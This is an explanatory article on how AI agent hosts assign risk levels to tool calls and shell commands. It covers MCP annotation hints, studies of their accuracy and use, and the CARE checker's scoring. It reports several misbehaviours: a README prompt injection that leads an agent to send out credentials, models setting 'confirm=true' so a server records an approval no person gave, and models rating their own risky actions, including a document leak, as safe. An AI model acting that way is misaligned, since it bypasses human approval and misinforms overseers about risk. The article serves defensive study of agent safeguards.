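# Classifying the risk of AI agents' actions from safety flags

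## What does it mean to classify an action's risk from flags?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by acting on a computer. It reads files, runs commands and calls outside services, then uses the results to choose its next step. Some of these actions can delete a week's work or leak a password, so many agent products check actions before running them. The check records a few simple properties of the action, known as flags, such as whether it destroys data, uses the network or requests more permissions. It then uses the flags to assign a risk level, for example low, medium or high, which determines whether the action runs at once, waits for a person's approval or is blocked.

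An agent's planner, usually the language model itself, chooses the next action, which is either a tool call or a shell command. A tool call is a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments, such as `get_weather` with the location "New York". The host, which is the application that runs the model, forwards the request to the program that provides the tool. A shell command is a line of text, such as `ls`, that the operating system's command interpreter executes.

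A tool's author can publish flags with it, and these published flags are called annotations. A shell command has no published flags because the planner composes it on the spot, so software has to work out the flags from the command's words.

### One action, from proposal to decision

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to rebuild a project from scratch. To clear the old output first, the agent's planner proposes `rm -r build`, which deletes the `build` folder and everything in it. A classifier reads the command before the shell receives it. The destructive flag is on because `rm` removes files. The network flag is off because nothing in the command opens a connection. The third flag, for administrator rights, is off because the command doesn't contain `sudo`, the usual way to run something with those rights.

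A simple rule can turn flags into a risk level: no flags mean low, one means medium, two or more mean high, and the level is unknown if the text doesn't show what the action does. Real scoring is more elaborate, and a later section examines it. Under this rule, the deletion is medium risk. This host asks the user before allowing medium-risk actions, so the user clicks yes and the agent deletes the folder.

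All of this is static classification, which means judging an action from its text and declared properties without running it. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of this kind for shell commands, with the same three exits, called ALLOW, WARN and DENY. The checker receives the command and some facts about locations, such as which folder is the agent's workspace and where symbolic links lead, but not the user's request, the conversation or the planner's reasoning. It therefore gives the same verdict to a deletion the user asked for and one prompted by a hostile web page, provided the wording and location are the same.

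A risk level helps the host decide which tool calls to ask the user about. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a common standard for connecting AI applications to external tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the form of that control to the application's developers. A host could follow the recommendation by asking about every call, but users would then get a prompt for every directory listing. Using risk levels to ask selectively is an improvement only if the levels are right often enough.

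Three rates describe how often a classifier is right or wrong. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous and 90 harmless, and the classifier stops 8 of the dangerous ones and 9 of the harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of dangerous actions that it stops, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, is the remaining 20%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that it stops, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. The false-positive rate is different from the share of stops that are false alarms, which here is 9 out of 17, or about 53%.

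A published rate also depends on what counts as a stop. An action that waits for approval has not run yet, but a tired user may still approve it without much thought. CARE normally has a language model decide its WARN cases. When Liu and colleagues test CARE without that model, they count both WARN and DENY as blocked. Counting only DENY could have lowered the detection and false-positive rates, but could not have raised either.

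### Destruction, network use and extra rights

An action is destructive if it removes or overwrites something that already exists. The Model Context Protocol schema contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, such as creating a file or appending a line. This definition applies whether or not the data can be recovered. Moving a file to the bin and erasing it are both destructive, but the first can be undone with a click, while the second may be permanent. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, describes a proposed `reversibleHint` that would separate these cases and be independent of the destructive flag.

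An action can also be irreversible without being destructive. Sending an email deletes nothing, but it can't be undone. Deleting a build folder with `rm` is permanent but harmless, because the next build recreates the folder. A host that checks only the destructive flag will ask for confirmation before moving a file to the bin or deleting the build folder, but will send the email without asking.

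An action uses the network when it exchanges data with another machine, which creates two separate risks. Fetching a web page brings in text that a stranger wrote. Language models follow instructions they find in content and, according to a March 2026 post about annotations on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's. The fetched page may therefore corrupt whatever the planner does next. Uploading a file sends data out, which may leak a secret immediately. A single network flag covers both actions, so a host cannot use it alone to allow reading but restrict sending. Dumbris makes this complaint about MCP's version of the flag.

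At least one related design has a separate flag for half of the problem, untrusted content. The *WebMCPAnnotation interface* in the documentation for Puppeteer, a browser-automation library, includes an `untrustedContent` hint for tools whose output may contain third-party material.

It is also unclear what counts as "outside". According to the Model Context Protocol post, "external" might mean anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, which documents the company's MCP tools, marks all of them as reaching the outside because they contact the company's own backend. That reading is defensible, but a host can't use a flag to tell tools apart if it is on for all of them.

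The privilege escalation flag marks an action that requests rights the current process lacks. The standard sign is `sudo`, but *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a runtime checker for agents' actions, also includes database statements that grant an account all privileges. The flag does not cover the use of rights the process already holds, which is a large omission.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that runs in a container (an isolated environment for one program) whose settings include passwords and keys for other services. Every shell command the agent runs inherits them. An attacker plants instructions in the project's README, and the agent follows them as part of its normal analysis and sends the keys out in a network request. The network flag might catch this, but the escalation flag cannot, because the attack requires neither additional rights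 nor a software bug. An agent that already runs as administrator is the extreme case. It never needs `sudo`, so the escalation flag stays off on the machine where a mistake would do the most damage.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of the agent OpenClaw, tests escalation and over-privilege separately. To test escalation, the researchers ask the agent to run commands with root privileges, the highest a system offers. To test for over-privilege, they give it simple tasks and observe whether it performs operations that the tasks did not need. A checker that reads only the command cannot determine whether an operation was needed, because that depends on the task.

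### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

MCP calls its annotations hints. Since the March 2025 revision, a tool's author can set four true-or-false hints, plus a display title that has no bearing on risk. The meanings and defaults below come from the protocol's schema, and the last column comes from the March 2026 post.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
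|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may perform destructive updates; false means additive updates only | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

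The destructive and idempotent hints are meaningful only if the tool is not read-only. All four hints default to the riskiest value, so if a file-listing tool has no hints, clients should treat it as one that may delete things and connect to the internet. The Model Context Protocol software kit for C# specifies that clients should assume the destructive hint is true when it is missing. Setting `readOnlyHint` to true removes the concern about deletion, but `openWorldHint` stays true until the developer sets it to false.

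Readers tend to mistake the "idempotent" flag for "harmless". The MCP documentation for the web framework Nuxt gives an example of a tool that deletes a user account, with both the destructive and idempotent hints set to true. Deleting the same user a second time has no further effect, so the risk lies in the first deletion.

The hints only partly match the three flags above. One hint covers destruction, another covers network use but mixes two dangers, and none covers privilege escalation. In practice, clients rely mostly on `readOnlyHint`. According to Dumbris, VS Code's Copilot asks for confirmation on every tool that lacks it, ChatGPT's developer mode uses it to label tools READ or WRITE, and Claude Code uses it to determine which tools may run at the same time.

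A hint also describes a whole tool, while risk depends on the particular call. A file manager that can read or delete, depending on an argument, needs a destructive hint even when a call only reads. A tool that runs shell commands is the extreme case. It can run any command, so its only honest hints are the worst-case ones, and a classifier has to read the command itself. A draft proposal named Tool Resolution would reduce this problem for other tools by letting the client submit the actual arguments before the call and receive hints for that call alone.

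This doesn't establish whether an author's hints are true, which the next section covers. Under the protocol, clients are supposed to distrust hints unless they trust the server that sent them.

The four hints also can't mark a password or a medical record. The Model Context Protocol post lists five proposals on annotations that the community had filed by March 2026. Two were drafts: Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, by authors at GitHub and OpenAI, and the broader Comprehensive Tool Annotations. The other three, each for a single hint (`secretHint`, `unsafeOutputHint` and `trustedHint`), had the status "Proposal".

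The draft on trust and sensitivity goes furthest. As Dumbris summarises it, the draft would label a tool's responses as well as the tool itself, and a session's sensitivity could rise but never fall. Once the agent had read a salary file, everything it did in that session would count as happening in the presence of salary data. He also describes two simpler ideas, a `sensitiveHint` for tools that return credentials or personal data and an `egressHint` for tools that can send data out. The `egressHint` would separate the two dangers that `openWorldHint` combines.

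He expected those two to arrive in a future revision, but they have not so far. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, still lists both large proposals as drafts. Its agenda does not include the three single hints, though the charter says the agenda is not exhaustive. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July revision, has no entry on tool annotations. Neither does the Model Context Protocol site's index of final and accepted proposals, which has entries as late as 5 October 2026.

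The slowness is partly deliberate. According to the post, the project has kept the set of hints small on purpose, and every new hint is judged by what a client would do differently on seeing it. That test seems fair, and `egressHint` would pass it easily, since a host could allow reading from the web and still ask before sending any data out.

### Target and extent

Even a complete and accurate set of flags records only the kind of action an agent is about to take. The harm it would do depends on its target and how much it affects. For example, `rm -r` sets the same flags whether it deletes a build folder or the user's home directory.

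Liu and colleagues therefore score the path separately from the command, and score reading and writing differently. Displaying `/etc/os-release`, a system file that names the installed version of Linux, gets a low score even though the file is in a protected directory. Appending a line to `/etc/profile`, in the same directory, gets a high score because that file runs at login and the change would outlast the session. Even reading a file gets a higher score if the file contains secrets, because reading a secret can itself do damage.

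*Risk Classification*, the documentation of a small checking tool called Patchwork, defines five risk levels, and its examples show how an action's target affects its rating. Reading a source file is rated "none", while reading `.env`, where projects keep their keys, is "high". Editing a button's code is "low", editing the project's configuration is "medium", and writing to the system's `/etc/hosts` is "critical". A plain request to GitHub's public interface is "low", but a similar request to the address that serves a cloud machine's metadata is "critical".

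Extent is harder to infer from flags. Patchwork has a flag for recursive deletion with a broad scope, separate from its flag for destructive commands, but often the command doesn't show how broad the deletion is. `rm -r build` looks the same whether the folder contains 3 files or 30,000, and only a checker that is allowed to read the disk can tell the difference. For some tools, the extent is an amount of money. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a third-party summary of advice from OpenAI, recommends that developers rate each tool low, medium or high based on its reversibility, level of access and financial impact. But a fixed rating for each tool can't distinguish a $5 refund from a $50,000 one, so someone has to check the arguments as well.

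### Five sample actions

The following sections return to five ordinary actions by a coding agent. The table shows the flags that someone reading only the text would assign to each action, and the risk level that the crude rule from the start produces from those flags.

| Action | Example command | Destructive | Uses the network | Asks for more rights | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List files | `ls` | no | no | no | low |
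| Delete a build folder | `rm -r build` | yes | no | no | medium |
| Copy a build to a server | `scp -r build server:/srv/app` | no | yes, outward | no | medium |
| Run the project's test script | `npm test` | not visible | not visible | not visible | unknown |
| Create a folder and move files into it | `mkdir archive && mv *.log archive/` | no | no | no | low |

The deletion and the copy have the same risk level for unrelated reasons. The copy's risk depends almost entirely on the target, and the line is the same whether `server` is a test machine or the one that customers use.

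The last action chains two commands in one line, so the second runs only if the first succeeds. Moving a file is hard to classify as destructive or additive because it removes the file from one place and adds it to another. The table lists moving a file as harmless because no data disappears if all goes well.

The test script is harder to classify because its name doesn't show what it does. `npm` is the package manager for JavaScript, and `npm test` runs whatever commands the project's own configuration lists under "test". Those could be two hundred quick checks or a script that first empties a database. Patchwork's documentation rates `npm test` "low" in its overview of levels, among the safe commands, but "medium" in its list of examples, with the remark "external process". The inconsistency looks like an oversight, but there is a reason for each rating, since test scripts are usually harmless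 but the command doesn't guarantee it. "Unknown" would be a more accurate label. It records a lack of information, so it doesn't belong between low and medium on the scale, and a host still has to decide how to handle it. A host that follows the reasoning behind MCP's defaults will assume the worst and ask every time the agent wants to run the tests.

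## Can flags declared by tools and models be trusted?

A tool's author writes its MCP hints, which may not match what the tool does. Flags can also come from the model that proposes an action, which can rate it in the same tool call, or from a second model that reads and labels thousands of tools in advance. These three sources have different information and can be wrong for different reasons.

| Who declares | What it can know | What it can't know | What could bias it |
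|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's author | What the code does, including effects that the name doesn't show | The arguments of a particular call and the other tools in the session | A wish to spare users prompts, a copied template, or malice |
| The model that proposes the action | The user's request, the conversation and the exact arguments | What the tool's code does beyond its description | Commitment to its own plan, or hostile text in the conversation |
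| A second model that labels in bulk | The text or code of every tool, judged by one standard | Who will use the tool, and for what | The wording of its instructions, or the author's own account of the tool |

### The dispute over untrusted hints

MCP's designers debated whether clients could trust tool annotations before adding them to the protocol. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. According to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post, the designers compromised. Under the specification, every annotation is a hint that clients should distrust by default, and each client can decide how much weight to give it based on what it knows about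 the server.

This replaces the question of whether a hint is true with the question of whether the server is trustworthy. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can answer that. Someone who installs a server found on the internet usually can't, yet according to the post, most clients take installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it. The user is then treated as having vouched for the server's hints, probably without having seen them.

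Spahr-Summers's objection applies mainly to hints that a tool is safe. A dishonest author gains little by labeling a harmless tool destructive, because this only causes an extra prompt. The harmful lie is setting `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool that deletes files. A client can therefore accept warnings from any source and require a trusted source only for hints that would remove a safeguard. The protocol's cautious defaults fit this policy because a missing hint counts as a warning.

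The post also distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which are enforced. An annotation that is useful only when it is true belongs in the authorization layer or the runtime, according to the post. By that test, a client that skips a confirmation because of a `readOnlyHint` is using the hint as a contract, even though nothing enforces it. The post recommends using hints for the user interface and relying on deterministic controls, such as network restrictions, for safety.

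### What authors declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the hints that tool authors publish. Their snapshot of the official MCP registry, the public list of servers, contained 18,688 distinct servers on 27 July 2026. They excluded 9,454 that had no remote address, because examining those would have meant running their code. They asked the other 9,234 for their lists of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and nearly all the rest failed to connect.

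At least one hint appears on 74.0% of the tools, and all four appear on 61.7%. These shares are high partly because a single publisher, `io.github.pipeworx-io`, supplies 45.0% of the tools and sets all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the shares fall to 52.8% and 30.3%.

The destructive hint is often filled in where it has no meaning. Authors set it on 65.8% of all tools, but most of those tools are also marked read-only, so the hint is meaningful on only 12.9% of all tools. It declares that the tool may destroy something on only 3.1%, or about 3,000 tools. These last two figures hardly change without the dominant publisher.

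Many authors seem to set hints from a template. One combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% without the dominant publisher. Other authors distinguish between their tools, but only roughly. Among servers that use hints, the median server gives the same combination to 79.4% of its tools.

The 3.1% figure would be reassuring if about 3% of tools were in fact destructive. Trofimov and Novikov's census can't be used to check this, because they recorded which hints were present but never called a tool. They also decline to infer what the tools' developers intended.

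Evidence from source code suggests that destructive tools are more common. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to list every tool in 40 code repositories from the same registry, and counted 319 of the 1,519 tools, or 21%, as destructive. The comparison is rough because the 40 repositories over-represent popular projects and the paper defines "destructive" more broadly than the protocol does. Its definition covers any tool that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Even so, the gap between 3% and 21% is too wide to treat the census as a count of dangerous tools. Many developers of such tools have probably declared nothing.

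### What hosts do with the declarations

Yao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a person gets to approve a destructive call. The host can prompt the user before it forwards the call. The server can also prompt the user through elicitation, by sending a question that the host relays. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server has to refuse the call or run it without an answer.

For the server side, they selected 1,000 of the registry's 17,554 eligible repositories: the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 chosen at random. They read the code without running it. A rule-based program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, using signs such as verbs in the name, annotations and confirmation code. They sampled 366 of these. Two language models from different companies labelled each tool independently, and a third settled disagreements. This process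 classified 269 tools as destructive.

The flagging program missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories with complete lists, so Yao and colleagues added the missed tools to their estimate. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. About 70% have neither a confirmation nor a destructive hint, and about 20% have only the hint. The split between those two groups is very uncertain (the interval for the 70% figure runs from 43% to 88%), but their sum is fairly stable.

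Most servers therefore leave the question to the host. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. By default, 32 have no approval step for an ordinary MCP call, and seven ask for approval first. Of the other two, Codex CLI decides from the annotations and Qwen Code lets a language model decide.

On the other 39 hosts, a destructive hint changed nothing, because they either prompt the user with or without it or don't prompt even when it is set. When a tool's author honestly warns that the tool deletes files, users of these hosts get no extra protection. The read-only hint can still affect what a host does, as it does in VS Code.

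An AI coding agent traced these call paths in the source code, and a second agent from another vendor traced 20 of the hosts and agreed on every outcome. Yao and colleagues also ran some hosts against a test server that could do nothing more destructive than delete notes held in memory. With a destructive hint as the only safeguard, five hosts deleted a note without prompting the user. The user had asked for the deletion, so it did no harm, but the run confirms that the hint didn't trigger a prompt in those hosts.

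Some well-known commercial products do better. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share of unapproved combinations among applications fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. They relied on documentation for these products because they couldn't read the code.

### Asking unless the author says the tool is safe

The 60.7% comes from pairing each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 open-source applications, weighted so that the sample represents the registry. A pair counts as unapproved if the tool can run without approval under default settings. Yao and colleagues calculated that the unapproved share would drop to 5.4% if every host prompted for approval before running every tool except those whose author had marked them read-only or non-destructive.

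The drop is so large because most developers of destructive tools don't declare whether their tools are safe, and under this rule a missing declaration triggers a confirmation prompt. The remaining 5.4% are tools that the labellers judged destructive, but that their developers declared safe and whose servers don't ensure confirmation. Since every host behaves the same way under this rule, 5.4% is also roughly the share of destructive tools that would run without a prompt because they were wrongly declared safe. This is the closest either study comes to an error rate for hints.

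The true rate could be higher, because the 5.4% covers only tools that the rule-based program flagged. Adding the ones it missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The true rate could also be lower, because some of these authors may have followed the protocol correctly. A tool that sends messages is destructive under the study's definition, but it may be merely additive under MCP's schema, in which case `destructiveHint: false` would be correct.

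The calculation also assumes honest servers, and it uses annotations written when the destructive hint had almost no effect. If hosts started to prompt for everything not marked safe, authors would have a new reason to mark their tools safe, and an error rate measured today might no longer be accurate.

The rule would also make users answer more prompts for harmless tools. Among tools that the program flagged but the labellers judged not destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. As a classifier, the rule has a detection rate of about 95% and a false-positive rate of about 83% on this group.

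That group isn't typical of harmless tools, because each one had a suspicious feature, such as a verb like "send" in its name. A plain search tool is more likely to carry a read-only hint and so avoid the prompt. But the rule would still prompt for every tool without hints. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, that means at least 26.0% of all tools, or 47.2% of those outside the dominant publisher's collection. Yao and colleagues measure whether a prompt exists but don't check that anyone reads it, so the gain in safety depends on users paying attention to prompts that are often unnecessary.

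The alternatives they consider have worse problems. If every host relayed the servers' questions to the user, 56.7% of pairs would still run unapproved, because few servers send such questions. If every destructive tool refused to run without a person's answer, no pair would run unapproved, but 71.0% would end in a refusal, because most hosts can't relay the question. A more promising variant of the prompting rule would skip the prompt only for tools marked read-only. This would catch tools wrongly marked non-destructive, but it would add still more prompts. It seems the better default for a host that prioritizes safety, since the only assurance it accepts from tool authors is that a tool is read-only.

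### The model that proposes the action

Some servers already trust the acting model to declare that an action is confirmed. An estimated 8.9% of destructive tools have a safeguard that the model can satisfy by itself, usually an argument such as `confirm=true`. When Yao and colleagues tested such a safeguard on the same five hosts with the same harmless deletion, the model set the argument itself each time, so the server received a confirmation that no person had given.

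OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, explicitly asks the model to rate the risk of its actions. OpenHands' *Security* explains that the software adds a required `security_risk` field to every tool that isn't read-only. The model must fill in this field when it writes the tool call, so a proposal to run `rm -rf /tmp/cache` arrives with the rating HIGH. Because the software reads the rating from the tool call, the check needs no extra model call.

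The documentation defines four risk levels. LOW covers reading and listing, MEDIUM covers changes to user data such as editing files, and HIGH covers dangerous operations such as deletion and privilege escalation. UNKNOWN is for complex or ambiguous commands. By default, the `ConfirmRisky` policy requires user confirmation for actions rated HIGH or UNKNOWN and lets the rest run.

Under these definitions, listing files is LOW and deleting the build folder is HIGH. Copying the build to a server is harder to classify. The closest example in the documentation is an API call, rated MEDIUM, and that rating would let the copy run without a prompt even if customers use the server. The acting model may rate the copy more accurately, because its context includes the conversation and perhaps the project's deployment notes. Unlike a static checker, it can also distinguish a deletion that the user requested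 from one that nobody mentioned.

None of this happens unless a developer enables it. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* tells developers to configure both the component that supplies the rating and the policy that acts on it. Yao and colleagues accordingly list OpenHands among the hosts that have no approval step by default.

The two OpenHands documents also differ on which model rates the actions. The first describes a rating inside the tool call, while the second says the component uses a separate model "to avoid conflicts with the main agent". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, supports the first account, describing the agent as rating its own actions.

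Text in the conversation can change a model's rating of its own action. One OpenHands demonstration asks the agent to print "hello world" and mark this as a high-risk action, which triggers a confirmation prompt only if the model changes its rating as told. Text from a hostile web page could lower a rating in the same way. OpenHands acknowledges that the model "can be manipulated" and now offers rule-based analysers alongside it. When a developer combines them, the highest rating applies, so a LOW from the model can't override a HIGH from a rule. A host should treat any declaration it can't verify this way, using it only to add caution.

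### Tests of self-ratings

Even without an attacker, a model may rate its own proposals too favorably. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this on ten models by placing the same action in different parts of a conversation. In the baseline, the model rated an action that appeared in a user's message. In the other versions, the action was part of the model's own output, and the model rated it either in the same turn or in the next one.

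The clearest result is for code repairs, because the researchers could run tests to find out which ones worked. They measured how well the ratings separated working repairs from broken ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the model rated the repair one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. The models gave their own repairs higher ratings, especially when the repairs were broken.

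The researchers had no such independent test for risk, but the ratings moved in the same direction. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, and 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. The action's position in the conversation mattered, while telling a model in words that it was the author or giving it a larger reasoning budget made little difference.

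OpenHands collects its risk rating in the same turn as the action, the arrangement with the lowest score in the code test. This is a reason to doubt the rating, but it doesn't show how often the rating is wrong. Khullar and colleagues used simple, short tasks rather than long agent sessions, and they didn't test OpenHands. A drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 also doesn't show how many dangerous commands would be rated MEDIUM. Khullar and colleagues suggest an easy remedy, moving the action into a fresh context before asking for the rating, but OpenHands would then need the second model call that its design avoids.

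An older study, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to ask the model whether an action is risky anyway. It tested nine models in three ways, using the same 328 risky scenarios with simulated tools. The models recognised a danger more than 98% of the time when asked about it in the abstract. When shown the full record of an agent taking the risky action, they called it risky in 60.3% to 88.4% of cases, depending on the model. They acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases when placed in the agent's position just before the mistake.

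So a model can often identify a risk when asked about it, even if it would otherwise take that risk. Requiring the model to fill in a safety flag is at least a way of asking, and might lead it to use knowledge that it otherwise wouldn't.

Tang and colleagues built the scenarios from runs in which agents had already done something risky, which lowers the last figure. Every scenario was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests, and the study gives no false-positive rate for them. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones, although in the study the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it didn't shrink as models became more capable.

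Neither study measures how often a model fills in OpenHands' field correctly. Doing so would require comparing an agent's ratings with the known risk of actions it proposed during real tasks.

### A second model that labels in bulk

A separate model isn't rating its own plan, and it can apply one standard to a whole catalogue. In *Agent Skills*, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) used one to rate 40,285 skills from a public marketplace. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. The researchers gave each skill's name, description and main instruction file to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, and told it to choose one of four risk levels based on the worst outcome it could foresee.

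| Level | Meaning | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Reads public or harmless information | 54% |
| L1 | Reads private information | 5% |
| L2 | Changes something in a limited or generally reversible way | 30% |
| L3 | Can move money, destroy data permanently, change the system or run arbitrary commands | 9% |

These levels avoid one defect of the MCP hints by separating private data from public data and reversible changes from permanent ones. Like the hints, though, they describe a whole package rather than a particular use. Copies also distort the share of listings at each level. The researchers found that 46.3% of listings have the same name as at least one other, and the risk figures appear to include them all.

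Ling and colleagues report no check of the risk labels against human judgement, and they don't mention this in their section on limitations. The label in one of their published examples may be too high. The model put a skill at L3 because it handled "financial assets through balances and trade history", but if the skill only reads balances, it should be L1 under the instructions. The model could also rate a skill too low, because it saw the main instruction file but not the scripts that may come with it. The skill's author wrote that file, and a dishonest author could describe a dangerous skill in harmless terms.

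Yao and colleagues also used language models as labellers, but took more precautions. They let the models read the code itself and instructed them to treat it as untrusted data and ignore any instructions inside it. They also tested the models on 24 tools from copied repositories, 20 of them altered to have a known kind of confirmation, and on 30 artificial servers. Both models classified the confirmation correctly in every case.

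Two people then labelled 60 of the sampled tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58 tools. They also agreed on whether the tool was destructive for 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had labelled an action as destructive when the people thought it was reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would reduce the number of tools labelled destructive by about 12%.

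The two labelling models also agreed with each other more often on confirmation (95% of tools) than on destructiveness (89%). Whether an action is destructive is partly a matter of judgement, while whether code asks the user before it acts is a matter of fact. The models labelled actions destructive more readily than the people did. If Qwen did the same, Ling and colleagues' 9% would be too high, but the scripts missing from its input could make the figure too low.

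## How does a program turn a command into flags and a risk level?

CARE, the shell-command checker described earlier, is a useful example because Liu and colleagues published most of the numbers it uses to work out a command's risk from its text. It gives each command four scores between 0 and 1, for how risky the program is, how sensitive the files are, how closely the line matches known dangerous commands, and whether its structure is suspicious. CARE multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the results, and compares the total with two thresholds to choose ALLOW, WARN or DENY.

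The scores serve as flags but can also record degrees of risk. A network flag is either on or off, while CARE can score a download as less risky than a change to the system's startup jobs.

### From text to a syntax tree

The same command can take many forms, so CARE first rewrites it in a standard one. For example, `sh -c "ls"` starts a second shell just to run `ls`, so CARE reduces it to `ls`. It also tidies quotation marks, decodes some encoded text and undoes common disguises. The rewriting runs once, in a fixed order, and never starts another program. Liu and colleagues deliberately limited this step rather than try to recover everything a command might mean. CARE also keeps the original command, so later steps can search both versions.

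A parser called bashlex then turns the standard form into a syntax tree, which shows the grammar of the line. For `mkdir archive && mv *.log archive/`, the tree contains two commands joined by `&&`, each with a program name and arguments. This prevents some simple mistakes, such as treating `echo "rm -r build"` as a deletion because the line contains `rm`. In the tree, `echo` is the program and the quoted words are its argument, so the command only prints them.

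The structure score also comes from the tree. CARE looks for a few risky constructions and uses the highest value it finds:

| Construction | Structure score |
|---|---|
| Passing output to an interpreter such as `bash` or `python`, which may run it | 1.00 |
| Having the shell execute generated text as a command | 0.90 |
| Inserting one command's output into another, two or more levels deep | 0.60 |
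| The same, one level deep | 0.30 |
| Passing output to an ordinary program, such as a text search | 0.05 |

Joining commands with `&&` isn't in the table, so it adds nothing.

If the parser fails on a line that contains a high-risk word, CARE blocks the command immediately, so that an attacker can't avoid the check by writing something the parser can't read. If the unparsed line has no high-risk word, CARE continues with the remaining steps.

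### The command's class

CARE looks up the program's name in a list of about 250 to find its class. There are nine classes, plus UNKNOWN for names that aren't on the list. The last two columns below, calculated from the published scores, show what each class contributes to the total after its weight of 0.3 is applied, and the result if nothing else about the command adds to the score.

| Class | Examples | Class score | Contribution | Result on its own |
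|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ_ONLY | `ls`, `cat`, `grep` | 0.00 | 0 | ALLOW |
| WRITE_LOCAL | `cp`, `mv`, `mkdir` | 0.15 | 0.045 | ALLOW |
| UNKNOWN | any program not on the list | 0.35 | 0.105 | ALLOW |
| NETWORK_FETCH | `curl`, `wget`, `rsync`, `scp` | 0.40 | 0.12 | ALLOW |
| EXECUTION_CHAIN | `bash`, `eval`, `source` | 0.60 | 0.18 | WARN |
| WRITE_SENSITIVE | writes to `/etc/` or `/boot/` | 0.70 | 0.21 | WARN |
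| PRIVILEGE_OR_PERMISSION | `sudo`, `chmod`, `chown` | 0.75 | 0.225 | WARN |
| PERSISTENCE | `crontab`, `systemctl` | 0.80 | 0.24 | WARN |
| RESOURCE_ABUSE | endless process creation | 0.85 | 0.255 | WARN |
| DESTRUCTIVE | `rm -rf /`, `mkfs`, `shred` | 1.00 | 0.30 | WARN |

A command's name alone is often not enough to determine its risk. CARE can raise the class score, up to a maximum of 1, when the context is risky, for instance when `chmod` opens a file to every user. Some programs also have special rules. `dd`, which copies raw data, becomes DESTRUCTIVE when it writes to a disk device, and the rule for `find` covers its ability to start a shell.

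Three of the classes roughly match the flags for destruction, network use and privilege escalation. But a command can have several flags on at once, while the formula uses only one class per command. `shred notes.txt` overwrites a file so that it can't be recovered, and its class score is 1.00. `sudo shred notes.txt` does the same with administrator rights, but its class score is 0.75 because the program name is now `sudo`. Adding a second risk therefore lowers the command's score unless CARE's context rules make up the difference. The formula also doesn't specify which program's class to use when a line runs several programs.

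### The paths it touches

CARE next finds every file path in the command, resolves each one to its actual location, and scores it by whether the command reads or writes.

| Kind of path | Examples | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | `/etc/shadow`, disk devices | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secret | cloud credentials, private login keys | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sensitive system folder | files in `/etc/`, `/boot/`, `/var/log/` | 0.10 | 0.70 |
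| The root of a system folder | `/`, `/etc`, `/usr` | 0 | 1.00, for destructive programs only |
| Workspace or temporary folder | the project, `/tmp` | 0 | 0 |

If a command has several paths, CARE uses the highest path score. Displaying `/etc/os-release` has a path score of 0.10 and a total of 0.03, so CARE allows it. Appending a line to `/etc/profile` has a path score of 0.70, and the class table assigns a class score of 0.70 for writing to `/etc/`. Together these scores contribute 0.42, which is enough for DENY.

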